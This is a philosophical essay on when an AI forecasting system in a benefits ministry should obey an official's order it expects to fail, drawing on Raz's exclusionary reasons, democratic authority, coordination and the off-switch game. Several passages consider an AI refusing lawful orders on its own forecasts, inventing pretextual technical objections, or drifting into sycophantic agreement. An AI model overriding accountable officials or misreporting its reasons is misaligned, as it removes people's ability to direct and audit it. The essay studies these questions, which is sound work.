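Now suppose the ministry has scored both parties on 200 past questions about whether a rule would work. The system was right on 170 of them, or 85 per cent, and the deputy minister on 140, or 70 per cent. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to disagree on 72 questions, with the system right on 51 of those and the deputy minister on 21. The system would get 30 fewer answers right if it always followed her, so on accuracy alone she fails the normal justification thesis.

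Accuracy is only a rough guide to how well someone satisfies the reasons that apply, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Applying a bad rule loses 10, while holding back a good one loses 5. In the case least favourable to the system, all 30 of its mistakes are bad rules applied, and all 60 of the deputy minister's are good rules held back. Each then loses 300, so with these stakes and these records, the deputy minister can at best match the system.

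Rondel quotes Raz's example of an investor who knows a financial expert who reaches the right decision in 20 per cent more cases than the investor does. Raz says that letting the expert's advice tilt the balance will sometimes improve the investor's results, depending on how often the investor makes mistakes. The margin here is similar. The system's 170 right answers are about 21 per cent more than the deputy minister's 140, so if either of them is in the expert's position, it is the system.

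A better record does not always settle who should have authority. Hershovitz imagines a doctor, Dave, who is ill and knows slightly more about his illness than his colleague Eboo does. But Dave's emotional involvement biases his choice of medicine. If Eboo would choose better without that bias, he has authority over Dave on this question despite knowing less. An AI system could be in Dave's position if training it to avoid complaints had led it to overestimate the failure rate of any rule that might annoy claimants. Its scored record would normally reveal this bias, but not if the record came mostly from other kinds of rules.

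The overall figures can also conceal a part of the domain where the official is better. Let 140 of the 200 questions be about matching records and 60 about how local offices will respond to a rule:

| | Right on record matching (of 140) | Right on local offices (of 60) | Total (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 133 | 37 | 170 |
| Deputy minister | 89 | 51 | 140 |
| System, following her on local offices only | 133 | 51 | 184 |

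The deputy minister easily passes the test on questions about local offices, and a system that followed her on those questions would do better than either party alone. But the income-matching rule raises a question about record matching, so any authority she has over that order must come from something other than her judgement of whether the rule will work.

### Coordination among offices

Hershovitz points out that a body able to enforce a solution to a coordination problem can have legitimate authority over the matter without any claim to better judgement. Raz defines a coordination problem as one in which the great majority have sufficient reason to do whatever the great majority is likely to do. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on.

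Suppose the ministry has 40 regional offices, which exchange records whenever a claimant moves. They can match income by calendar month or by four-week pay period. The system thinks months are better. It values the result at +6 if every office uses months, +5 if every office uses pay periods, and −4 if one office differs from the others, because they cannot read the records it sends. The deputy minister orders pay periods, and the other offices will follow her. The result is +5 if the system complies and −4 if it uses months, so it should comply. It has no reason to stop thinking that months would have been better. This would be true even if she had chosen by tossing a coin, because the only belief her order should change is the system's forecast of what the other offices will do.

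The income-matching order is a harder case, because the offices could coordinate equally well on having no such rule. Coordination may still restore the deputy minister's authority, since the normal justification thesis compares ways of acting across a domain. Suppose half of each party's mistakes on the 200 questions were serious and half were minor. Her mistakes then produce a total loss of 450 and the system's 225, so following her adds a loss of 225, or about 1.1 per order. If having every office act the same way is worth more than that per order, the ministry does better when the system follows her, even though she is the worse forecaster.

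The system might do better still by following her except where it forecasts a large loss, as it does here, if no other office did the same. But if every office made exceptions whenever its own forecasts were bad enough, none could rely on the others, and much of the benefit would disappear. This is a reasonable defence of general obedience in a ministry with 40 offices, but a poor one where a single central system processes all 10,000 cases, because that system may have no one to coordinate with.

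### Democratic standing

The deputy minister can also claim the right to decide because she is accountable to the voters through parliament. Many philosophers think this kind of accountability can create a duty to obey even a poor decision.

Thomas Christiano bases the argument on equality. People who must live under shared laws disagree about what those laws should be, and they can't all have their way. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano argues that a democratic assembly publicly shows that its members are equals by giving each an equal say. Someone who then overrides the result claims a larger say than everyone else. The duty to accept the result therefore doesn't depend on the majority being right. Christiano draws the limits of this duty from the same principle, since an assembly that attacked the equal standing of some citizens would destroy the basis of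 its own authority.

Hershovitz argues against Raz on similar grounds. We care how a government reaches its decisions and object to those made behind closed doors even when they are good, whereas we don't care whether a doctor consulted the literature or a colleague as long as the treatment is right. His reasons include people's interest in running their own lives and the respect due to them as rational agents. He concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right". On this view, a government could satisfy the normal justification thesis and still be illegitimate because it silenced part of its population, while a fair government could be legitimate without satisfying it. He adds that a fair procedure that kept producing disasters might undermine the values that justified it.

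Rondel's version of the objection compares two identical decisions, one reached by a democratic vote and the other by a non-democratic procedure. If legitimacy depends only on how sound decisions are, the two have the same authority, and a democracy would lose its claim to rule as soon as a more competent group of experts appeared. Rondel also considers citizens who have never voted for a winning party. They think every election has produced the wrong result, yet they can reasonably accept the results as binding because the terms were fair. He does not think fairness is enough, because drawing one ballot at random would be as fair as counting them all, and nobody would want to be governed that way. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* similarly bases legitimacy on a combination of sound decisions and fair procedure.

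Estlund denies that knowing better makes someone the boss. He requires political power to be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and Rondel explains why expertise has difficulty meeting this requirement. Reasonable people disagree about which outcomes are best, so they disagree about who the experts are. In the ministry's dispute, then, neither the deputy minister's twenty years running a benefits office nor the system's 170 right answers can give either of them the right to decide.

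Raz had several replies. He accepted that political participation is valuable in itself, and that this may justify tolerating somewhat worse decisions. In 2006, he went further and wrote that a duty to obey whoever a majority elects, if people have one, "is no problem for the service conception". The duty is then one of the reasons that already apply to citizens, and following elected officials helps them to fulfil it. Hershovitz had already rejected a strategy of this kind. He argues that if every true theory of legitimacy can be added to the normal justification thesis as a further reason, the thesis rules nothing out and is no longer a theory of legitimacy. He also thinks the strategy is a misreading of Raz. For an order about prescription drugs, Raz's test is whether following it leads to better decisions about prescription drugs, and the value of having decided democratically is a separate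 matter. Rondel is milder, granting that the reply makes Raz's account less narrowly concerned with results but finding that it still treats democracy as a means. *The Limits of Razian Authority* examines the charge that Raz's test fails to rule out rational and expert dictators, and considers it stronger than the complaint that he places no limits on what authorities may order.

The dispute is more about why the deputy minister's order binds than about whether it does. If Raz's broader reply succeeds, the public's reasons include a reason to be governed through accountable officials, and she can pass his test despite her 70 per cent. If it fails, her authority has a source that his test leaves out. Her democratic standing does not depend on the gap between her and the system. But if a ministry relied on the narrow test, her authority over the system would shrink as it improved from 85 per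 cent to 95 or 99, and only the value of coordination would support her authority.

The independence condition supports the same conclusion when the reasons at stake are the public's. A person may have good reason to choose her own friends even if someone else would choose better ones. Similarly, a public may have good reason to govern itself through people it can dismiss, even if a machine would forecast better. This also bears on who should set the values of +5 and −10, which no forecasting record could settle. Parliament can set them or leave them to an official who answers to it.

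A deputy minister has democratic authority only indirectly. On a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the assembly has authority in its own right, while the executive has it as a means of carrying out the assembly's decisions. Her order therefore binds on this ground only within her legal powers. Even valid laws may fail to create moral duties for some people on some issues, and Viehoff calls these cases "authority gaps" in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*. He suggests that democratic states may have fewer of these gaps, but he doesn't claim that they have none.

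The objection to overriding a democratic decision is that whoever does it takes more than an equal say. An AI system has no equal say of its own, but its refusal would give the people who built and tuned it more say than anyone else, so the objection applies to them.

### Darwall on the standing to give orders

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Darwall argues that the normal justification thesis overlooks the standing to make demands, which is part of authority and which someone doesn't gain just by being useful to follow. Suppose a woman would do better financially by following her investment adviser's instructions than by making her own decisions. The thesis implies that the adviser has authority over her, yet if she ignores him, he cannot demand that she obey or hold her to account.

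A statistician at the tax office could easily have been right on 190 of the 200 questions. The system would then do better by following her than by relying on its own judgement, and worst by following the deputy minister. Still, it would be very odd for her to order the system to stop matching records, and odder for the ministry to discipline its staff because the system did not comply.

Raz answered that a power to impose duties is different from a right to rule. In his sense, someone has a duty if a reason applies to them whatever their goals and replaces some of the competing reasons, even if nobody else has a right to its performance. A defender could add that the adviser's instructions are only conditional recommendations, since his client is free to give up some profit, or that by the independence condition it matters more that the client run her own affairs. These replies help with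 the adviser but not much with the statistician, because the ministry is not free to give up on paying people correctly and the system has no affairs of its own to run. Treating the statistician as a theoretical authority would be simpler, since the system needs no order from her once her view has changed its forecast.

Darwall's other objection is that the thesis offers the wrong kind of reason. Someone might be better off believing a claim, but this advantage would not be evidence for it. In the same way, he argues, the benefits of treating a person as an authority do not make her one. The encyclopedia entry argues that he draws this conclusion too quickly. For Raz, someone who has the right sort of reason to follow orders really is under a duty, and is not merely acting as if there were one. Whether or not Darwall is right about authority, his comparison explains what is wrong with sycophancy,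 because the advantages of agreeing with the deputy minister are not evidence about the rule.

Christiano gives a more troubling case, adapted from Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he would run it worse than anyone else they could appoint. By following their orders he slows production, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. One response is that authority can exist only within a minimally just system of cooperation. Another, from Nathan Adams, adds conditions to Raz's account. Those who give orders must be sufficiently trustworthy, and they must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what others have reason to do. The deputy minister would do badly on the second condition if she ordered the rule and then told claimants that the computer had decided.

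### Hurd's challenge

All these arguments assume that an order can be a reason to act. Heidi Hurd is one of the philosophers who find practical authority incoherent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On her view, the law can only advise us on what we ought to do, and we should follow the advice only as far as it persuades us.

If she is right, separating belief from obedience has no basis, because a system could never have good reason to carry out an order it still thought wrong. If it accepted the advice to apply the income-matching rule, it would no longer think the order mistaken, and if it rejected the advice, it would have no reason to comply.

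The argument is that any rule or order will sometimes require the wrong thing, and to find out whether this is one of those times, the subject has to examine the considerations the order was supposed to settle. It seems irrational to ignore them, but a subject who acts on them is deciding for itself. Raz's main reply is that the subject should look only for clear cases in which to override the rule, and otherwise follow it. For example, before applying an order, a system could check whether it would stop every payment in a district, without reconsidering whether the policy is wise.

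This reply is more convincing when applied to people than to AI systems. A busy clerk saves time and avoids errors by not reconsidering every instruction. A system that can produce a new forecast in seconds, and is right more often than the official, saves little time by not reconsidering and may make more errors. If avoiding deliberation were the only advantage of obedience, Hurd's argument would be quite strong for such a system.

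The grounds already described offer better answers. An order can change the facts of the case. When the deputy minister orders pay periods and 39 other offices comply, using months becomes a mistake, and the system can see this without accepting that pay periods were the better choice. An accountable official's decision within her powers is also a fact of the case. On Christiano's view, people already have a duty to treat one another as equals, and a democratic decision triggers that duty. A system that considered all the facts, as Hurd asks, would have to consider these.

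Hurd might say that such reasons are ordinary ones that the order has triggered, so the word "authority" adds nothing. That may be right. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, argue for starting with a much thinner notion, in which practical authority is normative authority over action rather than belief. Separation does not need the word; it requires only that some orders give the system a reason to act without being evidence that the action was the best one available.

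### What each ground requires of belief

Hurd's argument does succeed against orders that the system has reason to obey only because of the expertise of the person giving them. If the system should apply the rule because the deputy minister is better at judging whether such rules work, then her judgement is strong evidence that this rule will work. The system can't consistently obey her because she is more reliable and also leave that reliability out of its forecast. If it has already taken full account of her opinion in its forecast and refusing still looks better, her expertise gives it no further reason to comply.

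Coordination and democratic standing are reasons to follow an order, but they are not evidence about the forecast. The system can consider the official's opinion, estimate the probability at 0.63, and still have reason to apply her rule because other offices rely on it or because the decision is hers to make. Many orders rest on more than one kind of reason. An experienced official may deserve some deference about local offices and also have the legal power to decide. In that case, the system should revise its estimate only as far as her experience justifies.

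| Why the order binds | Must the system's estimate of the rule move? | What would remove this ground |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: the official is the better judge of whether the rule will work | Yes, because her reliability is evidence about the rule | A record showing that she is not the better judge |
| Coordination: many offices need to act alike | No; only its forecast of what other offices will do | The other offices do not follow her, or there are none |
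| Democratic procedure: an accountable official has decided within her powers | No | She lacks the power, or the procedure denies people equal standing |

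## Obeying without agreeing

When an order binds because other offices rely on it, or because the decision is the deputy minister's to make, it gives the system a reason to apply the income-matching rule but not to change its forecast. The system still puts the chance of failure at 0.80, so it estimates the expected value of applying the rule at −7. (If the system has allowed for her opinion, the chance is 0.63 and the value about −4.5, but the argument is the same.) On Raz's theory, the system may still believe the expected value is −7 but should leave that out of its decision.

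### The two parts of an order

Raz sorts reasons into two levels. A first-order reason counts for or against an action, as the hardship of a wrongly stopped payment counts against the rule. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, for some first-order reason. Exclusionary reasons are second-order reasons not to act on certain other reasons, whatever their weight. Rocchè (2026), in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, explains that Raz treats a legitimate order as both a first-order reason to do as ordered and an exclusionary reason not to act on the merits that the authority had the power to judge. Together these form a preemptive reason, which replaces some of the merits instead of being weighed alongside them.

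Rocchè's example is a soldier whose superior orders him to take a civilian's van. The soldier can see that the van has no military use. He should no longer act on that fact, but it is still a reason against taking the van. By contrast, if a friend releases you from a promise to help her move house, your reason to help is gone, and nobody could later complain that you ignored it. The hardship of wrongly stopped payments remains a reason against the deputy minister's order, so the system can still think her mistaken, and she still has to answer for the hardship.

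When two first-order reasons conflict, the stronger one wins. Raz held that an exclusionary reason always wins against a first-order reason it conflicts with, so it would make no difference if the system's estimate rose from 0.80 to 0.95. But the exclusion has a limited range. The deputy minister's order excludes the failure rate, the hardship and the savings, which she was meant to consider, but not the fact that the tax office's data feed broke down this morning.

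None of this restricts what the system may think or report, because Raz held that an exclusionary reason rules out acting on the merits but still allows thinking about them.

### The arbitrator

Raz also uses the arbitrator example to explain preemption. *Raz and Argument from Authority Part One* (2013) retells it as a quarrel between neighbours. One often works late and needs quiet in the evenings, while the other, Paul, needs loud music to unwind after a long day. They agree to take the dispute to an arbitrator and to follow her decision.

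Suppose the quiet is worth 8 and the music 6, so the arbitrator decides for quiet by a margin of 2. If Paul adds her decision to the original reasons as one more reason, worth 2, quiet has 10 and music still has 6. The margin has doubled only because he has counted the same reasons twice, once directly and once through the decision. This can give him the wrong answer when something new comes up. Say that Paul's sister is visiting for one night, which the arbitrator did not know and which adds 3 to the case for music. Music should now win by 9 to 8, but Paul's total still favours quiet by 10 to 9.

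The system would make a similar mistake if it weighed the hardship of wrongful stops against the deputy minister's order. She was supposed to consider that hardship before she gave the order, so the system would be counting it a second time.

Paul could also avoid double counting by ignoring the decision and going back to the original reasons, so this argument shows only that the decision and the merits cannot both count, not which of them to set aside. Paul's agreement to be bound settles that question for him, but for the system the answer depends on whether the order binds at all. Correcting someone who counted a reason wrongly is also different from counting it twice, and the system believes that the deputy minister has counted the failures wrongly. Raz would answer that people go to an arbitrator so that her count will replace theirs, and that they gain nothing if each of them keeps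 the right to redo it.

In *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Himma quotes Raz's claim that the function of authority is to mediate between people and the reasons that apply to them. An order can do this only if its subjects can tell what it requires without going back to those reasons. If the arbitrator had told the neighbours to do whatever was fair, they would still have had to work out what was fair. Similarly, an order to apply the income-matching rule "where justified" would preempt very little, and the system would be right to use its own forecast to carry it out.

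### What does an order exclude?

*Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons* (Hatzistavrou, 2012) distinguishes three readings of "leaving the merits out of the decision." The differences matter for models that write out their reasoning before they act, because a designer has to specify what that text may contain and an auditor has to read it.

| Reading | What the order rules out | What the system may write before applying the rule |
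|---|---|---|
| Motivational | Acting on the merits | That it expects the rule to fail, and is applying it because the decision is hers |
| Consideration | Thinking about the merits | Only that the order is valid, and what it requires |
| Reconsideration | Reopening the question | Its forecast, and whether the order applies to today's cases, but no weighing of the forecast against the order |

Raz said that he held only the motivational reading. Hatzistavrou separates a strong version from a weak one, using the case of a pilot whose commanders order her to bomb her own village. Disobeying would save her children. On the strong version, she should feel no pull towards disobeying. Hatzistavrou rejects this because the order has not removed her reason to disobey, and believing she has that reason without feeling moved by it would be like depression. On the weak version, she may feel the pull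 as long as it does not determine what she does. A designer who built the strong version into the ministry's system would have to make it give less weight to wrongly stopped payments. The system would then probably be less careful about them in its other work, where no order applies.

Some of Raz's critics attribute the consideration reading to him. As Hatzistavrou spells it out, the subject may not think about the opposing merits, use them in later related decisions, or go over them even idly, with no intention of changing course. The ban on later use would be especially damaging in the ministry. Once the deputy minister had ordered the rule, the system could not use its failure estimate to decide how many staff the appeals office would need. The ministry would then be short of staff when the appeals arrived, and an auditor looking for the system's real estimate in its other work would find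 nothing. The ban on thinking about the merits also makes it hard to notice a bad order, because the subject can't check whether the order reflects them even roughly or, some critics add, whether it falls within the authority's powers. Hatzistavrou doubts the second point, because a major whose colonel orders him to get married the next day can see, without weighing up the marriage, that this is none of the army's business.

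Hatzistavrou himself suggests the reconsideration reading, and he wants to combine it with the motivational one. By reconsidering an order, he means weighing its main merits again while being willing to act on the result. This leaves room for other kinds of thinking about the order. For example, a colonel ordered to train his regiment in a nearby forest every Thursday may ask whether a severe storm is a good enough reason to skip one week, or whether the order still applies after a fire has destroyed the forest. If the order is to train there once a month, he may choose the day. If it is to retreat when the enemy's main attack comes from the right, he may ask whether an attack on the right is only a diversion. He may even have worked out his own plan before the order arrived, as Hatzistavrou thinks he had a duty to do, but he should not then compare that plan with the general's order to see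 which is better.

The ministry's system can check whether the data feed is working, choose which night to run the cases, and keep the forecast it made before the order came. Under the reconsideration reading, it should not ask whether 0.80 is high enough to justify refusing. Hatzistavrou treats this restriction as a default that changed circumstances or a grossly illegitimate order can override.

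Hatzistavrou's best argument for the extra restriction is that other people need to be able to plan. If a man always treated his decision to marry as open, his partner could hardly plan a life with him. Regional offices that exchange records with the system are in a similar position. The restriction also has a practical argument in its favor when the system is a language model, because a model can reach dubious conclusions over a long stretch of text. Reconsidering whether to obey in each of 10,000 cases would give it that many chances to decide against obeying.

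His other arguments fit this case less well. He says that people who rely on a legitimate authority are more likely to end up with true beliefs about what to do, and that changing their minds afterwards may cause them unjustified regret. Those are reasons to share the authority's view. They make sense for a soldier who obeys because the general is the better judge, but the deputy minister is the worse judge of record matching, and her order binds for other reasons. Hatzistavrou also shows that people can keep themselves from reconsidering, using the example of old Bolsheviks who refused to believe that the party could be wrong to condemn their comrades in the purges of 1937, and suppressed their own judgement that the comrades were innocent. But the Bolsheviks gave up the belief along with the right to act on it, which is the failure that separation is meant to prevent in a government system.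 Separation needs the weak motivational reading. The ban on reopening the question is a useful addition as long as it applies to decisions and not to forecasts.

### Three decision rules

A designer who wants the system to take orders seriously could give it one of three rules. Let *p* be the chance that the income-matching rule will fail. The expected value of applying it is

5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p*,

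which is −7 at 0.80 and reaches zero at one in three.

A system that uses **weighing** treats obedience as one more good, with a value *w*. It applies the rule if 5 − 15*p* + *w* is at least zero, which means *w* must be at least 15*p* − 5. When *p* is 0.80, obedience has to be worth at least 7. A system that valued it at 6 would refuse this order, but would have obeyed if its estimate had been 0.73.

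How high *w* must be to secure obedience depends on the stakes. In this case a value of 10 would be enough for any estimate, since the most the rule can lose is 10, and the system would then behave just as if it excluded the forecast. But if a failure meant a loss of 100, as it might when the ministry extended the rule to pensions, the expected value at 0.80 would be −79 and the system would refuse. Raising *w* to 79 would fix that, but the system would then accept almost any ordinary harm in order to obey. A reward for obedience also gives a system a motive to get more orders, and a penalty for disobedience gives it a motive to avoid them, and a ministry wants neither.

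**Deference through uncertainty.** A system that places no value on obedience may still follow an official because her decision is evidence of what would be best. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2016, a robot does not know how good its human overseer would find an action it is considering. It can act at once, shut itself down, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, because she will stop the bad actions and allow the good ones.

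In the ministry's figures, applying the rule is worth 5 if it works and −10 if it fails. Suppose the system considers applying it without an order and gives it an even chance of failing. Applying it is then worth −2.5 and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking an official who always judges correctly is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, because she will allow the rule only if it is going to work. Now suppose the official is right 80 per cent of the time and the system puts the chance of failure at only 0.10. Applying the rule without asking her is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. Asking her is worth slightly less, 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 3.4, because she will now stop more good actions than bad ones.

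The same thing happens when the official gives an order. Suppose the system treats the order as a report that the rule will work, from someone who is right with probability *r*. The system starts at odds of 4 to 1 that the rule will fail, and the report changes these to 4(1 − *r*)/*r*. The system will comply only if the odds fall to 1 to 2 or lower, since the break-even chance of failure is one in three. That requires 8(1 − *r*) to be no more than *r*, so *r* must be at least 8/9, or about 89 per cent. The deputy minister is right 70 per cent of the time, so the system would not comply. Applying that figure to her order is generous, because a bare order is weaker evidence than a considered opinion.

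| System's own estimate of failure | Expected value of applying the rule | Value that obedience must have, under weighing | Reliability the official must have, under deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 67% |
| 0.80 | −7.0 | 7.0 | 89% |
| 0.90 | −8.5 | 8.5 | 95% |
| 0.99 | −9.85 | 9.85 | 99.5% |

The system therefore defers less as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. A system that had badly misread the files and put the probability of failure at 0.99 would listen only to an official who was almost never wrong. This approach also cannot make a system obey while it disagrees, because by the time the system complies, its estimate of failure has fallen to one in three or less and it agrees that the rule is worth applying. The approach is a sensible way to learn from officials, and much the same as the method for revising a forecast, but it leaves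 out every case in which obedience is needed, since those are the cases in which the system still disagrees.

**Exclusion.** The system separates the considerations that the deputy minister was meant to judge from those that she was not. It drops the first group, which contributes 5 − 15*p*, and weighs the value of obeying against the rest. Suppose obeying has a value of 1, and running the cases would delay another department's work, which has a value of −0.2 and was not hers to consider. The total is +0.8, so the system applies the rule. The estimate *p* does not appear in this sum, so the system complies whether *p* is 0.80, 0.99 or any other value. If the delay had a value of −3, the total would be −2 and the system would not comply. Exclusion is therefore less servile than placing a very high value on obedience, because considerations outside her authority can still outweigh the order.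 Which considerations are excluded depends on the limits of that authority.

If the system is well calibrated and receives 100 orders for rules that it gives a 0.80 chance of failing, about 80 of the rules will fail and 20 will work. The ministry loses 800 and gains 100, a net loss of 700 that the system could have prevented by refusing. Many of the deputy minister's other orders will be good, so the average loss from following her is much lower, at about 1.1 per order on the record of 200 questions, but that doesn't help the people whose payments stop. Raz accepted this kind of loss. He wrote in 1986 that if people could challenge every mistaken directive as mistaken, the advantage of having an authority would disappear. He meant the advantage of having a better guide than one's own judgement, and the deputy minister isn't one on this question. The defence of obeying her has to be that other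 offices could not rely on a system that followed only the orders it approved of, or that somebody accountable to voters should be the one to make the mistake.

### Advice, requests and orders

Each of the three rules is a good way to respond to something an official might say. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, points out that Raz applied the idea of an exclusionary reason to things as varied as promises, oaths, decisions, umpires' rulings, commands and expert advice. Moore thinks advice does not belong with commands. A forecast of rain changes only one's beliefs about whether a picnic will be wet, whereas a command from someone with authority creates a new reason to act. Raz said in his early work that expert advice could be exclusionary, but Moore, crediting Heuer, reports that Raz later seems to have changed his mind.

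On Raz's view, a friend's request creates a new reason to do what she asks but leaves one free to weigh that reason against others. The same is true of a threat, since someone under threat can still compare the threatened harm with what they would lose by giving in.

If the deputy minister says she expects the rule to work, the system should treat this as advice and revise its estimate. If she asks whether it could run the rule this week as a favour to the press office, that is a request, and the system should weigh the favour against the drawbacks. If she gives a binding order to apply the rule, the system should decide whether to comply without weighing the merits that were hers to judge. Much of what goes wrong with obedient systems can be described as confusing advice, requests and orders. A sycophantic system treats an order as advice and gives that advice too much weight. A system that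 refuses whenever its forecast is bad enough treats an order as a request. Her wording will not always show which she means, and a system that is unsure can ask her.

### Reasoning worse to act better

It still seems odd for a system to calculate that an action has a value of −7 and then ignore that value when deciding. Rocchè classes Raz's theory among what he calls indirect theories of decision-making, in which people reach a goal more reliably by not aiming at it. He writes that practical reasoning must sometimes "get worse to get better".

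He compares it with an example of Derek Parfit's. A woman is stranded in the desert, and a passing stranger could drive her home. She offers him a large reward, payable on arrival. But she never does anything she believes will be worse for herself, and she cannot deceive anyone. Once she was home, paying would be worse for her, so she would not pay. The stranger can see this and drives on. She would have been better off if she were disposed to keep her promises even when keeping them was worse for her. Parfit concludes that a theory of self-interest can consistently imply that people should acquire motives that will sometimes make them act against their interests.

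A government system that obeys only when it agrees has a similar problem. Suppose the system serves one of 40 regional offices, and the deputy minister orders all of them to match income by pay period. If the other 39 can see from its reasoning that it will return to calendar months whenever it forecasts better results from doing so, they have reason not to comply either. The need for a settled disposition to comply therefore grows as the system's reasoning becomes more open.

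Parfit also allows that a theory might give people reason to abandon it for a false one, if they could acquire the best motives only by believing the false one. A designer could do something similar to the ministry's system by training it to believe that officials' rules generally work. The system would then obey readily, but its forecasts would be useless. Rocchè argues that this solution is hardly available for law in a liberal democracy, and that people who obey a bad rule remember what is wrong with it. He suspects that following a method they know to be second best is mentally tiring, and that this may help explain why the rule of law is hard to sustain. He presents this as a hypothesis without empirical support, and he is writing about people rather than AI systems.

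Something similar may happen in training, though this too is conjecture. If a model is rewarded only for carrying out orders, it can earn the same reward by learning to carry them out despite unfavourable forecasts or by learning to produce favourable forecasts whenever somebody gives an order. If the second is easier to learn, the designer will unintentionally end up with a system that agrees with everything.

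The same knowledge is also useful to the ministry. Rocchè distinguishes an order that is wrong as a whole from a sound rule that gives a bad result in a particular case, and illustrates the second with an example from Frederick Schauer. A restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy customers, but the ban keeps out well-behaved dogs and lets in a pet bear. Any rule based on what is usually true will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss some it should. Even if the income-matching rule works well overall, it will stop payments to some seasonal workers whose employers report late, and miss some false claims whose records happen to match. A system that has persuaded itself the rule is right has no reason to look for these cases, but one that keeps track of the merits can list them for the deputy minister while still applying the rule to all of them.

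### Objections and defences

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether exclusionary reasons exist. Raz first argued that they explain some mixed feelings. If a soldier disobeys an unjust but legitimate order and this turns out for the best, people may want both to give him a medal and to court-martial him. Raz thought this was because the soldier had done the right thing on the merits but had acted on reasons he should have set aside. Moore replied that people have the same feelings when two ordinary reasons conflict. Rocchè adds that even if the feelings did show how people think about authority, people might be mistaken. The case for exclusionary reasons therefore has to rest on their usefulness, and so on the argument that authorities could not do their work without them.

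Moore's other early objection was that nobody can comply with an exclusionary reason. Such a reason requires that some other reason not cause one's action, but people cannot choose what causes their actions, and they can't have a duty to do what they cannot do. As Hatzistavrou reports the exchange, Raz answered that people at least control their motives through their beliefs. Hatzistavrou finds this unconvincing, since thirst, habit and fear move people without any reasoning. He answers instead that it is enough if the excluded reason need not determine what the person does. Smokers, for example, sometimes resist the urge to smoke. He also imagines a gangster who has been offered money to kill the man who murdered his brother. The gangster would have done it for the money, but he says he did it for revenge. A motive can therefore be strong enough to act on without being what moves someone.

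The objection is even weaker against an AI system. Whether or not the system can choose what causes its actions, its designers can influence this through training, and they can investigate it by changing the forecast and seeing whether the action changes. The gangster case is a bigger problem for the designers than for Hatzistavrou, because they would have only the system's own report of which motive it acted on.

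Daniel Whiting goes further than Moore in *Against Second-Order Reasons* (2017), denying that there are reasons to act, or not to act, on the basis of other reasons. If he is right, the deputy minister's order cannot give the system a reason not to act on its forecast. This would matter little for design, because it could still be a good idea to build a system whose forecasts do not determine whether it obeys. Building one is an ordinary action, and there are ordinary reasons to do it, such as reliable coordination or keeping decisions with accountable people.

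Two other critics accept that orders change how the merits bear on a decision but think that excluding the merits is too crude. Stephen Perry argued in the 1980s that a second-order reason might be a reason to give certain considerations more or less weight than they would otherwise have, so that excluding them altogether is only the extreme case. Suppose the system counted the merits at a tenth of their value. The −7 would become −0.7, and an order worth 1 would prevail. If a failure counted as −100, the −79 would become −7.9 and the system would refuse. Noam Gur, in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons* (2018), similarly prefers a settled disposition to obey, which sufficiently strong reasons can overcome.

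An advantage of these proposals over Raz's is that the system can refuse a harmful order even when nobody foresaw the harm. Under exclusion, it can refuse only if someone has drawn the order's limits correctly in advance, and people who draft limits do not foresee everything. The disadvantage is that refusal depends on the system's own forecast. A system that overestimates harm would refuse lawful orders, and officials could not predict when. I expect a careful ministry to want some of each, with exclusion for ordinary orders and exceptions for a small number of grave harms that no order can authorize. That is close to Gur's view in practice, except that people, not the system, decide the exceptions.

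Rocchè raises a version of another worry, that exclusionary reasons contribute nothing. Following Andrej Vassiliou, he separates a theory of what people ought to do from a method of deciding what to do, and notes that exclusion might belong to neither. It might be only an intermediate goal, a state in which the excluded reasons do not move anyone, which people could reach by various methods. But if all that finally matters is acting well on the merits, why not choose the method that achieves this directly, without the intermediate goal? Raz's treatment of lucky mistakes adds to the worry. Someone who means to obey a wrong order, but by a slip does the right thing instead, has conformed to the merits without being moved by them, and Raz counts this as fortunate. If the exclusionary reason does not count against this outcome, it is fair to wonder what it contributes.

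The deputy minister and the system dispute the merits of the rule, so telling them to "use whichever method does best on the merits" would only restart their argument. They can agree on a narrower question, whether the forecast determined the action, which an auditor can investigate without first deciding who was right about the rule. If a slip happened to spare 10,000 claimants, they would benefit, but the auditor would still have to report that the system had not done what it was told.

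Defences of exclusion support the same conclusion. Nathan Adams's *In Defense of Exclusionary Reasons* (2021) replaces Raz's emphasis on motives with a focus on what can justify a choice. Some choices are the kind of choice they are only because people make them on a restricted set of grounds. A job might greatly help an applicant who is in debt, but a panel that counted this would not be appointing on merit. Similarly, the system's forecast is a good reason against the rule, but the system cannot use it as a ground for declining a lawful order. This suits public administration, where officials already have to give reasons from a permitted list. However, a permitted reason can be a pretext. If the system found technical faults only in orders it expected to fail, its stated grounds would be acceptable but its forecast would still determine its decisions, so motives cannot be ignored completely.

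Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, concentrates on the role of exclusionary reasons outside the law, where Raz used them to explain how a duty differs from an ordinary reason. If they do explain that, abandoning the concept would mean finding a new account of promises and moral obligations as well as orders. This is a reason to keep the concept, but it does not show that any particular order excludes any other reasons.

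### Exclusion in a trained model

Raz was thinking of people who understand that they are under an order and set certain reasons aside. A language model may contain nothing that corresponds to this. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights adjusted in training, and none of them is an explicit rule to disregard the merits of an order. A designer can write that rule into the model's instructions, but we would still need to know what the model does with it.

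Rocchè does not discuss AI, but his suggestion that exclusion might be a goal that different methods could achieve is helpful here. He also borrows Daniel Dennett's idea of competence without comprehension. Termites build elaborate castles, and there are good structural reasons for the design, but no termite has those reasons in mind. More than 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its height, and very few knew what they were making. A model might likewise exclude the merits without representing that it was doing so.

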